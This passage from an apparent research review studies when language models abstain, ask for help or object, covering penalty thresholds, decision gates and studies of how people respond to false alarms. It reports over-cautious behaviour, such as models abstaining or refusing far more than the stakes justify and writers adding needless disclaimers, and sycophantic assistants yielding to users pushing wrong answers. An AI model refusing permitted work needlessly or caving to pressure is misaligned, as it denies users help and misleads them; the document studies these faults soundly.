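Many larger models also respond little to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (*Honesty over Accuracy*, November 2025) tested 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, on questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and neither figure changed much as the penalty rose.

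At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 90% right averages −9.1 points per question. The same model should answer nearly everything when the penalty is 1. Abstaining at the same rate whatever the penalty is therefore a fault mainly at the higher penalties.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions can't override training that rewards any answer over no answer. Moon's results suggest a narrower limit, at least for small models, because one added line made them abstain on nearly everything but didn't make them follow the threshold. The test of the 11 models also can't show whether a model ignored the penalty or was almost certain of its wrong answers, because it didn't compare each decision with the model's confidence.

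Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, made that comparison in January with a test called RiskEval. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points and asked models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, to state how confident they were in their answers. The abstention rate again barely changed, even when the prompt told the models to use their confidence in deciding. Their stated confidence also changed little with the penalty, which is appropriate. By contrast, the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested gave different probabilities when the prompt included the stakes.

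Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with an explicit threshold and found a stronger response. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. According to the scores that Moon reproduces, where abstaining earns zero, they averaged between −0.05 and −0.31 at the 75% threshold and between −1.01 and −1.50 at 90%, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on all 4,326 questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score at 75% and the worst at 90%.

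The frontier studies differ in their models, questions and wording, so they don't show why some models responded and others didn't. The newest frontier models in these studies came out in late 2025, and later models may behave differently.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) gives good evidence that a model's confidence influences whether it abstains. If it didn't, that would be another possible reason for a model to ignore the stakes.

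In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four possible answers each and measured its confidence in the answer it chose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor tested. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. The prompt did not set this threshold, but it did include the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

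To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was processing a question. They pushed the activations towards or away from the pattern they had recorded when the model was confident. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They attributed about two thirds of this effect to shifts in the model's confidence and about a quarter to changes in how it turned confidence into a decision.

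The researchers derived the two patterns from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstention option. Pushing the model towards one pattern could therefore have directly changed its inclination to abstain, as well as its confidence in its answer.

The same study gave the models explicit thresholds. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious when the threshold was low. At a threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Choosing one of the four answers at random would be right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question at that threshold.

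It was hard to get some models to abstain at all. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when it was free to choose. The study therefore shows that several models can act on their confidence once a prompt gets them to abstain, but not that they usually do.

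### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model has a usable probability but doesn't apply the threshold, ordinary code can compare the two. Wang and colleagues tried this using the models' stated confidence. On the hardest set of questions, at penalties of 10 or more, this method raised the score of every model they compared. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

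They take this as evidence that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. But at such high penalties, almost any rule that makes a model abstain more will raise its score. None of the ten models reached zero, the score for abstaining every time. On these questions, the models' calibration errors ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points, so poorly calibrated probabilities were also a large part of the problem.

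For the external threshold, Moon used a different measure of confidence. In a new conversation, Moon asked each checkpoint whether its earlier answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Moon then calibrated that probability on questions with known answers and released the original answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. The table compares this method with letting the models decide for themselves when given the extra line about abstaining.

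| Threshold | Answered, model decides | Answered, external threshold | Accuracy, model decides | Accuracy, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

With the external threshold, the share of questions answered can't rise as the threshold rises, because the code releases only answers above it. The external threshold clearly improved the overall score at 50%. At 75% the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90% it was slight. The gain at 50% probably came from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear sign that the external method was better at choosing which questions to answer when both methods answered the same number.

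For these results, Moon based the conversion on answers to the test questions themselves, leaving out each question's own answer when applying it to that question. To test unfamiliar questions, Moon worked out the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects. At the 75% threshold, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than always abstaining, presumably because a given level of self-assessment meant a higher chance of being right on TriviaQA than on PopQA. When Moon worked out the conversion on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but still beat the models' own decisions at the 50% threshold.

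Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, met the same difficulty in October with a more elaborate method. They used 8,000 labelled examples to train a separate component to judge whether answers from Qwen3-14B were correct. It released answers to 31% of new TriviaQA questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the model's own assessment released answers to 20%, of which 23% were wrong. On NQ-Open, a different set of questions, the trained component also scored better than the filter on average, but worse than always abstaining.

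A developer who adds an external threshold to an assistant therefore needs labelled cases from the work the assistant will do. The number of cases needed may be manageable. In a separate test at the 75% threshold, Moon found that OLMo 3 with an external threshold scored worse than always abstaining when the conversion used 100 labelled questions, but better when it used 200. Labels for objections would be harder to collect because they must include mistakes that nobody noticed at the time.

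### Training models to follow the threshold

The alternative is to train the model itself. Mohamadi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn higher rewards. A right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0. They trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty on wrong answers.

Training can give a model a stricter threshold for answering. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with no penalty got about 15% wrong. Training with a penalty of 1 reduced this to below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it learned to abstain on everything. On competition mathematics, a somewhat larger model got 11.4% wrong when trained with no penalty and 2.75% wrong with a penalty of 10, when it abstained on about a third of the problems.

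However, each of these copies has roughly one threshold, and an assistant needs different thresholds for a test database and a live one. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on prompts that stated varying penalties, and it abstained only slightly more often as the penalty rose. A company could use different versions of an assistant for different kinds of work, but that wouldn't help when the stakes change mid-conversation.

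Terven and colleagues give one reason a single model may be slow to learn the rule. In their kind of training, the model learns by comparing each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question. Under their version of the scoring rule, raising the threshold lowers the reward for every answer, right or wrong, by the same amount. This doesn't change how answers compare with each other, so the model can learn about the threshold only when some of the sampled responses abstain. Their reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across three training runs.

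Moon tried a simpler form of training on OLMo 3, with examples of when to answer and when to decline at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds instead of two, the rates fell as the threshold rose, as they should, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, the share it answered at the 75% threshold rose from 5% to 93%. That result comes from a single training run, and a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, responded better to the two-threshold training.

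### From a model's own answers to a user's mistakes

A model could estimate quite accurately how often it recalls dates incorrectly and still be unable to estimate how often companies forget to update their planning documents.

Higher stakes can also be a reason either to hold back or to speak up. A model should be more willing to abstain when a wrong answer carries a heavier penalty, but it should warn a user who is about to delete a live database, because the loss there comes from silence. A model that has only learned to hold back when a lot is at stake could do well on every test of abstention and still fail to warn that user.

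Most of the thresholds in these experiments are also far higher than the ones that matter for serious mistakes. Moon's main tests used thresholds from 50% to 99%, while the threshold for the live database was between 0.2% and 2.7%. The closest comparison is with scoring rules that make even a doubtful answer worth giving. Wu and colleagues included one in which a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost only 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 11% sure. Even a random guess among the four options meets that threshold, yet the models still refused some of the questions. GPT-4o made the same error when it abstained on 47% of questions at the 10% threshold. An assistant with this habit would stay silent when an objection is probably unnecessary but still worth raising because of what is at stake.

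Wu and colleagues point out that they tested only numerical penalties, while real risks usually appear in words, such as a mention of a patient's other illnesses. A model that ignores an explicit penalty of 100 points might still respond to the word "hospital", or it might ignore both.

GPT-5-mini was one of the models whose abstention rate hardly changed in RiskEval. But in a triage experiment by Yamin and colleagues, it caught many more emergencies when told how bad a missed one was. The model was judging somebody else's situation, and higher stakes called for more action, as they do with objections. A flat abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that stating the stakes would have no effect on objections.

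None of these abstention experiments measures objections, because none includes a user with a mistaken plan, but the same scoring method would work for a direct test. If a correct objection to the 30-day deletion earns 1 point, then under the simplest estimate of the stakes, a needless objection loses 0.56 points when the job runs on a test copy and less than 0.002 points when it runs on the live database. Researchers could tell the model those penalties, or only which database the job will run on, while keeping the request and planning document the same. They would count objections separately for users who were mistaken and users who were not. Because one added line changed Moon's results so much, they should also run every case with and without an instruction that invites objections.

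## Tests of explicit rules for when to speak

A gate is a short piece of ordinary code that decides whether to send a message, using a model's estimated probabilities and penalties for mistakes that are written into the code. Moon's external threshold was a simple example. In 2026, researchers built more elaborate gates for assistants that offer help unasked, for robots and for a writing system.

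### PRISM's two probabilities

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a gate for assistants that watch a person work and suggest things. At each moment a model estimates p_need, the probability that the user needs help, and p_accept, the probability that the user would accept the offer. The developer sets two costs: C_FA for an offer that the user rejects, and C_FN for staying silent when the user needed help and would have accepted it. Every other outcome costs nothing. The expected costs are then

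Speaking: (1 − p_accept) × C_FA

Silence: p_accept × p_need × C_FN

The gate speaks if the first is no larger than the second, which means that p_accept must be at least

C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

Suppose failing to offer needed help is twice as bad as making an unwanted offer. If the user has a 90% chance of needing help, the gate lets the assistant speak when the user is at least 36% likely to accept. If the chance of need is 20%, the user must be at least 71% likely to accept.

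PRISM first makes a quick estimate of p_accept. If the estimate is within ten percentage points of the threshold, the model reasons at greater length and estimates again. Further from the threshold, a better estimate would rarely change the decision. In one test, this second pass ran on about 11% of cases and raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 83.1% to 88.2%. The slowest 5% of responses took at least 196 milliseconds, compared with 176 without the second pass and 312 when it ran every time. F1 was lower when the second pass ran every time (86.8%) and when the margin was widened to 15 points (85.4%). If the slower estimates are better, using more of them shouldn't hurt, so part of the gain is probably noise.

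### Results on ProactiveBench

*Proactive Agent* (2024) introduced the test set, ProactiveBench, and built its events in synthetic contexts. ProactiveBench has 233 test clips of people coding, writing or going about daily life. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,800 examples from a larger teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. Three AI models then voted on whether the user needed help and would probably accept it.

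| | Recall | Precision | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 48.2% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 73.8% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 98.1% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 83.3% |
| PRISM | 98.9% | 77.1% | 22.9% | 86.6% |

The "false alarms" column shows the share of offers that were unwanted, which is 100% minus precision. Human experts also preferred PRISM to its teacher, with F1 scores of 84.9% for PRISM and 82.1% for the teacher. The AI judges agreed with the majority of seven volunteers on 89% of sampled events.

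The percentages imply that PRISM spoke on 231 of the 233 clips, and that the user wanted help in both of the clips where it stayed silent. The teacher spoke on 217 clips and was right to stay silent on 13 of the other 16. PRISM scored higher because users would have accepted 178 of its offers, compared with 157 of the teacher's. If PRISM had also spoken on the two remaining clips and those users had accepted, its F1 would have risen to 87.2%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that training improved the offers, but almost no evidence that the gate chose the right moments to make them.

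### When a crude threshold wins

A separate experiment tested the thresholds by themselves. Fu and colleagues used the untrained Qwen3-8B, without correcting its probabilities, and compared three rules.

| Rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 92.4% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
| Threshold that depends on need | 72.4% | 68.3% | 70.3% |
| Static threshold derived from the costs | 38.5% | 59.7% | 46.8% |

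The crudest rule performed best by a wide margin. The static rule stayed silent on 171 of the 233 clips, including 59 where the user wanted help. Fu and colleagues blame poor calibration. For example, suppose the user certainly needs help and an unwanted offer is twice as bad as missed help, so the assistant should speak only when the chance that the user would accept is above 67%. The model estimates this chance at 60% in 100 cases where 80 users would accept, and at 40% in another 100 where 30 would. The rule then stays silent in all 200 cases, though it should speak in the first 100.

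With the derived threshold, the assistant never speaks, so it misses 110 users for a total loss of 110. With a fixed threshold of 50%, it speaks only in the first group, making 20 unwanted offers and missing 30 users for a total loss of 70. If the model had correctly estimated 80% and 30%, both thresholds would have led to the same good decisions. The fixed threshold did better only because it happened to fall between the model's two distorted estimates. A threshold that depends on need has a further weakness, because an error in p_need also moves the threshold.

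Some of the fall in F1 could be intentional. F1 does not account for how harmful each kind of error is, and a developer who wants few unwanted offers should accept lower recall. However, a stricter threshold should have raised precision, but it fell from 72% to 60%. The offers the model was most confident in were apparently worse than the rest. Rescaling its probabilities would not fix that, because the cases would stay in the same order.

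There may also be a mistake in the code. An appendix gives the default threshold as C_FN × p_need / (C_FA + C_FN × p_need), which rises with need instead of falling. If unwanted offers (C_FA) and missed help (C_FN) are weighted equally and the chance of need is 10%, an assistant using this formula speaks at a 9% chance of acceptance, while one using the correct formula waits for 91%. If the static rule treats need as certain, the correct formula gives it a lower threshold than the need-dependent rule, so it should have spoken more often. It spoke half as often, which is consistent with the reversed formula. But another test fits the correct formula, because recall fell from 100% to 90% as unwanted offers were penalized more heavily relative to missed help. The ablation is a good warning about untested probabilities, but it can't establish how much of the damage they caused.

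Calibrating the trained model reduced false alarms from 25.2% to 22.9%. Fu and colleagues say adaptive thresholds beat fixed ones once the probabilities are calibrated, but their main comparison doesn't include the trained model with a fixed threshold.

### Acceptance or correctness

In PRISM's derivation, silence carries no penalty if the user would have rejected the offer. That is reasonable for optional help, but a user may reject an objection either because it is wrong or because they are in a hurry or attached to a mistaken plan. The probability of acceptance does not distinguish between these cases.

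Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that the 30-day deletion on the live database is a mistake, but the employee usually brushes off such messages and has only a 20% chance of accepting this one. If missed help is twice as bad as an unwanted offer, PRISM requires at least a 34% chance of acceptance, so the assistant would stay silent. With the same 20% chance, the earlier formula for objections requires the assistant to be only 1.4% sure of the mistake, so it should object.

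Much of the difference comes from the fixed penalties PRISM assigns to missed help and unwanted offers. PRISM would speak here too if the penalty for missed help were more than about 4.2 times the penalty for an unwanted offer. A low heeding rate is a legitimate reason to value an objection less, but it doesn't show whether the objection is correct. An assistant that learns only from what its user accepts may therefore learn to avoid subjects the user is stubborn about.

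The gate can also make the opposite error and object needlessly, because PRISM's derivation assigns no penalty to an offer that the user accepts. If the employee gives in to a needless objection and changes 30 days back to 90, that counts as a success for the gate.

In code completion, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) used 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers to build a filter that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion and hides those likely to be rejected. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites work by Mozannar and colleagues for the claim that optimising for acceptance leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. It also notes that a rejected suggestion can still help, for example by reminding a programmer of a function's name.

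In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions tended to accept more new ones, and acceptance also tended to follow longer gaps between suggestions. A gate trained on such data could send fewer warnings to people who dismiss warnings, regardless of how many mistakes their work contains.

A safer design would estimate separately whether the user is mistaken and whether they would listen, and use the second estimate only to reduce the estimated benefit of objecting. Fu and colleagues recommend hard safety constraints so that a gate like theirs can't suppress critical security warnings.

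### When a robot should ask for help

Pathak and Krishna's September study, *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), used correctness as the target. After a simulated robot fails at a task, for instance by dropping an object, it can either carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong.

Costs are in units of one retry. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If p is the probability that this diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

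Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

Asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The lines cross at p = 5/8.5, or about 59%. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because its expected loss is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks. If the penalty for a question is only 1, the lines cross at 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

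Pathak and Krishna gave the choice to six open models that can process images. When they raised the penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10, three models still asked every time. Llama asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. The prompt's wording affected Cosmos-Reason2 more than the size of the penalty did. It asked 89% of the time when the prompt stated the penalties, but 11% when the prompt stated the rule, because the model always reported 100% confidence.

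The best fixed policy needs only one measurement for each type of failure, the model's accuracy on 25 practice cases. If that accuracy is below the crossing point, the policy always asks; otherwise, it never asks. A model's confidence could in principle improve on this policy by identifying the cases it misdiagnoses. For three models, confidence closed none of the gap between the fixed policy and a perfect selector, and for a fourth it closed 8%. Pixtral was the exception, because the probabilities it assigned to its answer options closed 56% of the gap, although its stated confidence closed none.

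These models performed poorly at the task. From camera images, none did better than always naming the most common cause. The test sets were also small, with only 35 or 36 failures each. More capable models may predict their own errors better, but until a developer has checked that, measured accuracy is the safer input to the formula. For objections, the developer would record how often the assistant is right about retention periods, dates or prices, and use those rates. But a strong suspicion about a retention period would then count the same as a weak one.

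The value of asking also depended on how the person phrased the answer. Qwen2.5-VL reached 79% accuracy when the reply used the words of its answer options, and 54% when the reply described the same cause indirectly. At 54% accuracy, the average total penalty with asking is 8.6. If the model instead acted on its own guesses about the two main types of failure, the penalties would be 7.9 and 9.3, so asking would help little or not at all.

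### Executing, asking or refusing

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) adds refusal as a third option for robots that receive spoken or written instructions. This table gives the loss for each of three actions under four possible conditions.

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gate picks the action with the lowest expected loss. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe, the expected loss is 20(1 − p) for executing, p + 2(1 − p) for asking and 4p for refusing. The gate therefore executes when p is above 94.7%, refuses when p is below 40% and asks in between, much like Horvitz's two thresholds.

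To estimate the probabilities, Derner asks the model to classify the instruction ten times and to rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions combines the results. Across six versions of three recent small models, CATWAY's average loss on new household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.83 for a simple prompt to choose an action and 0.57 for a prompt that included the losses. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, but it was more cautious with harmless ones, carrying out 72% of the clear household instructions compared with 92% for the simple prompt.

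CATWAY's advantage was smaller in two new robot settings and on an outside benchmark. There, only two of the six model versions did significantly better with CATWAY than with the prompt that stated the losses. Some current models evidently perform almost as well as a gate when the prompt states the losses, and they need one response instead of eleven.

A gate that used only the ten votes was fragile. The votes were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, so the gate's decisions depended heavily on the parameter that converts votes into probabilities. For Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, ten votes for "clear" became a probability of 88.6%, and the gate asked a question every time. At the next lower parameter value, the probability would have been 89.7%, and the gate would have executed all of those instructions. The caution was defensible on household instructions, where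 38 of 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In the new settings, all 42 were right, so the questions were unnecessary. The gate's average loss there was 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the simple prompt and 0.04 for the same gate at the next lower parameter value.

CATWAY would not catch the mistaken request to delete records after 30 days. The request is feasible and permitted and has one obvious reading, so it counts as clear. A developer would have to add a fifth condition for instructions that are clear but probably mistaken, and collect labelled examples of them.

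### Fixing the estimates before the threshold

Derner's probabilities don't depend on the table of losses, so an operator can change the losses without refitting the estimator. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) describes a writing system that enforces a similar separation. The system is meant to reduce how often AI writers fill reports with disclaimers against criticisms that nobody has made.

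One agent lists possible criticisms of a draft. A second estimates how likely an ordinary informed reader is to raise each one, without considering how rigorous the user wants the report to be. Once those estimates are fixed, the second agent reads the user's instructions and chooses a threshold between 0.33 and 0.67, lower for users who want more rigour. The writer sees only the criticisms that meet the threshold. In an earlier trial, Chang showed the writer every criticism with its probability and told it to ignore the unlikely ones, but one rated at 10% still ended up in the text.

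Freezing the estimates prevents the second agent from raising one just because it is already inclined to include the point. This precaution makes sense for small models like those Yamin and colleagues tested, but the larger models that Wang and colleagues tested seem to need it less.

On 25 business drafts, Chang's system reduced needless defensive claims from 59 to 2. Simply telling the writer to avoid them left 7. A single AI model judged the results. Chang didn't test freezing separately from the other changes, so the experiment can't show how much freezing contributed.

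The estimates also leave out severity by design. With a threshold that never goes below 0.33, the assistant would never tell the user about a 20% suspicion concerning a live database. That is harmless for disclaimers in a business report, but a rule for objections has to allow a much lower threshold when the stakes are high.

### What simulated users leave out

Help was welcome in about three quarters of the ProactiveBench clips, but it is probably welcome much less often during most working hours. DeepSeek-R1 stayed silent in only 13 of the 73 clips where it should have. If it kept that rate and its recall of 98% where users want help at one moment in 20, about 94% of its offers would be unwanted.

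The simulated people also never get tired of interruptions. Each clip or failure is treated separately, so a gate is penalized no more for its hundredth needless message than for its first. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that how disruptive an interruption is changes during a real task. For example, an offer is less of a nuisance when the user is visibly stuck.

Scripted replies are more predictable than real ones. Derner's scripted user either clears up an ambiguity or confirms the instruction, and Pathak and Krishna's scripted user gives the same answer no matter how the robot words its question.

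The researchers chose the loss values themselves. Derner varied the loss for executing an unsafe instruction from 5 to 100, and CATWAY's average loss in the new settings stayed between 0.05 and 0.09, so the exact value mattered little there. Nobody asked real operators whether they would set the loss for refusing a clear instruction at four times the loss for asking a question.

A developer could close part of this gap by running a gate silently alongside an assistant in real use and having experts label a sample of its decisions, including decisions to stay silent. This would measure how often real users are mistaken and how many of those mistakes the gate would miss. Measuring how people react to objections would require the assistant to actually interrupt them.

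## What needless objections and missed errors cost people

Psychologists have studied how people respond to imperfect warnings for decades, often in simulated aircraft and control rooms. Their experiments give rough values for several quantities in the threshold formula, including how often people act on a warning and how often they notice a problem when the system gives no warning. Experiments with AI assistants are newer and rely more on users' opinions of the assistant.

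### False alarms and misses in warning systems

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 main trials the gauge left its safe range, and the students had to press a key as soon as it did. One group of eight had no help. Each of the other three groups had a different aid that gave spoken alerts. One aid was perfect, one was prone to false alarms and one was prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

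| Aid | Precision | Recall | Time to respond to a failure | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 20% | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The detection score measures how well the students told failures from normal readings. Students whose aid raised false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. The aid that tended to miss failures made no significant difference.

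The students still acted on 93% of the true alarms from the aid that also raised false ones, and 100% of those from the miss-prone aid. They mostly lost time, taking 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm instead of 0.4 with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. False alarms also made them worse at the joystick task while the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert, but they seem to have kept watching it.

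A drop of seven points over 32 false alarms is about 0.2 points per alarm. The earlier example of harm to later warnings assumed a full point per needless objection, which raised F to 24 minutes. At 0.2 points, F is about 8 minutes, and the thresholds fall from 93% to 82% for the test copy and from 2.7% to 1.0% for the live database. But 0.2 points is probably too low for an assistant, because the students could check an alert in a second or two and earned bonuses for doing well. Someone who has to find a policy document and message a colleague has more reason to skip the check.

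The miss-prone aid stayed silent in 32 of the 40 failures, and the students caught about 95% of those themselves. They had the gauge in front of them, they knew the aid would miss failures, and the screen showed after every trial whether they had been right. The employee with the wrong retention period has none of these advantages. The experiment therefore probably understates the harm from missed errors, and it can't show which kind of error is worse when a missed error destroys a customer database.

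### Which error damages trust more

Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms might do broader damage because people notice them at once, whereas a miss can go unnoticed until the trial ends. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two kinds of error equally noticeable to 68 people monitoring simulated drones for collisions. Misses and false alarms then lowered trust by similar amounts. People sensibly acted on alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

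In ordinary use, needless objections are much easier to notice than missed errors, so they probably affect users' trust more, even where missed errors do more harm.

A modest increase in false alarms may have little effect on trust. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images with an aid that boxed anything suspicious. The aid raised a false alarm on either 12% or 24% of the images without a mine, and the researchers adjusted its misses to keep it right 83% of the time in both settings. Trust didn't differ significantly between the two. One reason may be that precision fell only from 87% to 79%, still far above the 56% in the gauge experiment. The participants also got no feedback during the main trials, so they may not have recognised the false alarms.

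The aid didn't help them much, though. They were right on 81% to 82% of the images with it and 84% in the second block without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a finding by Wickens and Dixon that an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time can be worse than no aid. An overall accuracy figure like this is a poor target for objections, because it counts correct silence the same as a correct alert. If 1% of users are mistaken, an assistant that never objects is right 99% of the time.

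Some reviewers reach the opposite conclusion to Dixon and colleagues. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do. The stakes may explain part of the disagreement, since a false alarm in a pharmacy may mean checking a pill again, while a miss can send a patient home with the wrong drug.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the "cry wolf" effect by having people decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a decision aid's advice. The experiment had 354 participants and found a significant but moderate effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

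Stating the probability seems to help. In the game described in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, people took protective action more often when the forecast gave a probability than when it only told them to act. False alarms did more harm to the flat recommendation because it had sounded certain. A forecast that combined the two kept most of the benefits of each. Knocton and colleagues found that people trusted the aid somewhat more when they knew its false-alarm rate in advance. These results favour stating in an objection roughly how likely the mistake is.

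### People also follow bad advice

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid on 75% of the trials with what the researchers call "straight" advice. They did better when they followed it, with an average miss distance of 33, compared with 69 when they didn't. But they also followed the aid on 68% of the trials where it was wrong. Participants in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* agreed with an aid 87% of the time overall and 71% of the time when it was wrong. Since the aid was right in 87% of cases, they must have agreed with about 89% of its correct recommendations. Their own judgement made some difference, but they still accepted most of the aid's errors.

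People can also make the opposite mistake. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. The system made them more accurate, but they overruled some of its correct decisions and accepted some of its errors, so the pair did worse than the system would have alone.

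These results show that a needless objection can do more than waste time, which is all the simplest version of the formula counts. Some users who were right will give in and change a correct plan, for example by changing the 30 days to 90. Undoing that change might take ten minutes on the test copy and an hour on the live database, where the company would keep customer data for longer than it meant to. Dixon's students accepted 35% of the false alarms. If the same share of users who are right give in, and the other 65% spend the usual four minutes explaining themselves, F rises from 4 minutes to 6.1 for the test copy and 23.6 for the live database. The simplest thresholds then rise from 36% to 44% for the test copy and from 0.2% to 0.8% for the live database. If 71% gave in, they would be 51% and 1.5%.

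Fewer people may abandon a correct plan if the assistant asks whether the policy has changed instead of saying that 30 days is wrong, but none of these experiments tested that.

### How users rate a candid assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of an assistant built on GPT-5.4-mini. The candid version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Two others had instructions to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly, and the ordinary version had no such instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the candid version finished with the right answer on 82% of questions, the ordinary version on 60% and the strongly agreeable version on 9%.

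Two hundred people then discussed three policy topics, including the four-day working week, with one of the versions. After statistical adjustment, the candid version scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, on five-point scales. The agreeable versions scored no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests.

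In a second study, 198 other people wrote two complaint emails, asked for feedback and revised their drafts. Those with the candid version added about 15 words on average, and those with the ordinary version added 9. An AI grader that was not told which version they had used scored the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.34 points with the candid version and 0.29 with the ordinary one, and their final quality did not differ significantly. Candour lowered approval in the first study and had no detectable benefit in the second. The emails, about the wrong headphones and noisy neighbours, may have been too easy to write for better feedback to matter.

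The ratings don't measure how much harm a needless objection does. Policy opinions have no answer key, so Naveed and Fain couldn't separate correct disagreements from needless ones. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. If tone was the problem, a developer could fix it without making the assistant object less often. Although people rated the candid version lower, they didn't end conversations with it sooner. Those conversations averaged 3.6 exchanges, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary version.

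### Approval and benefit

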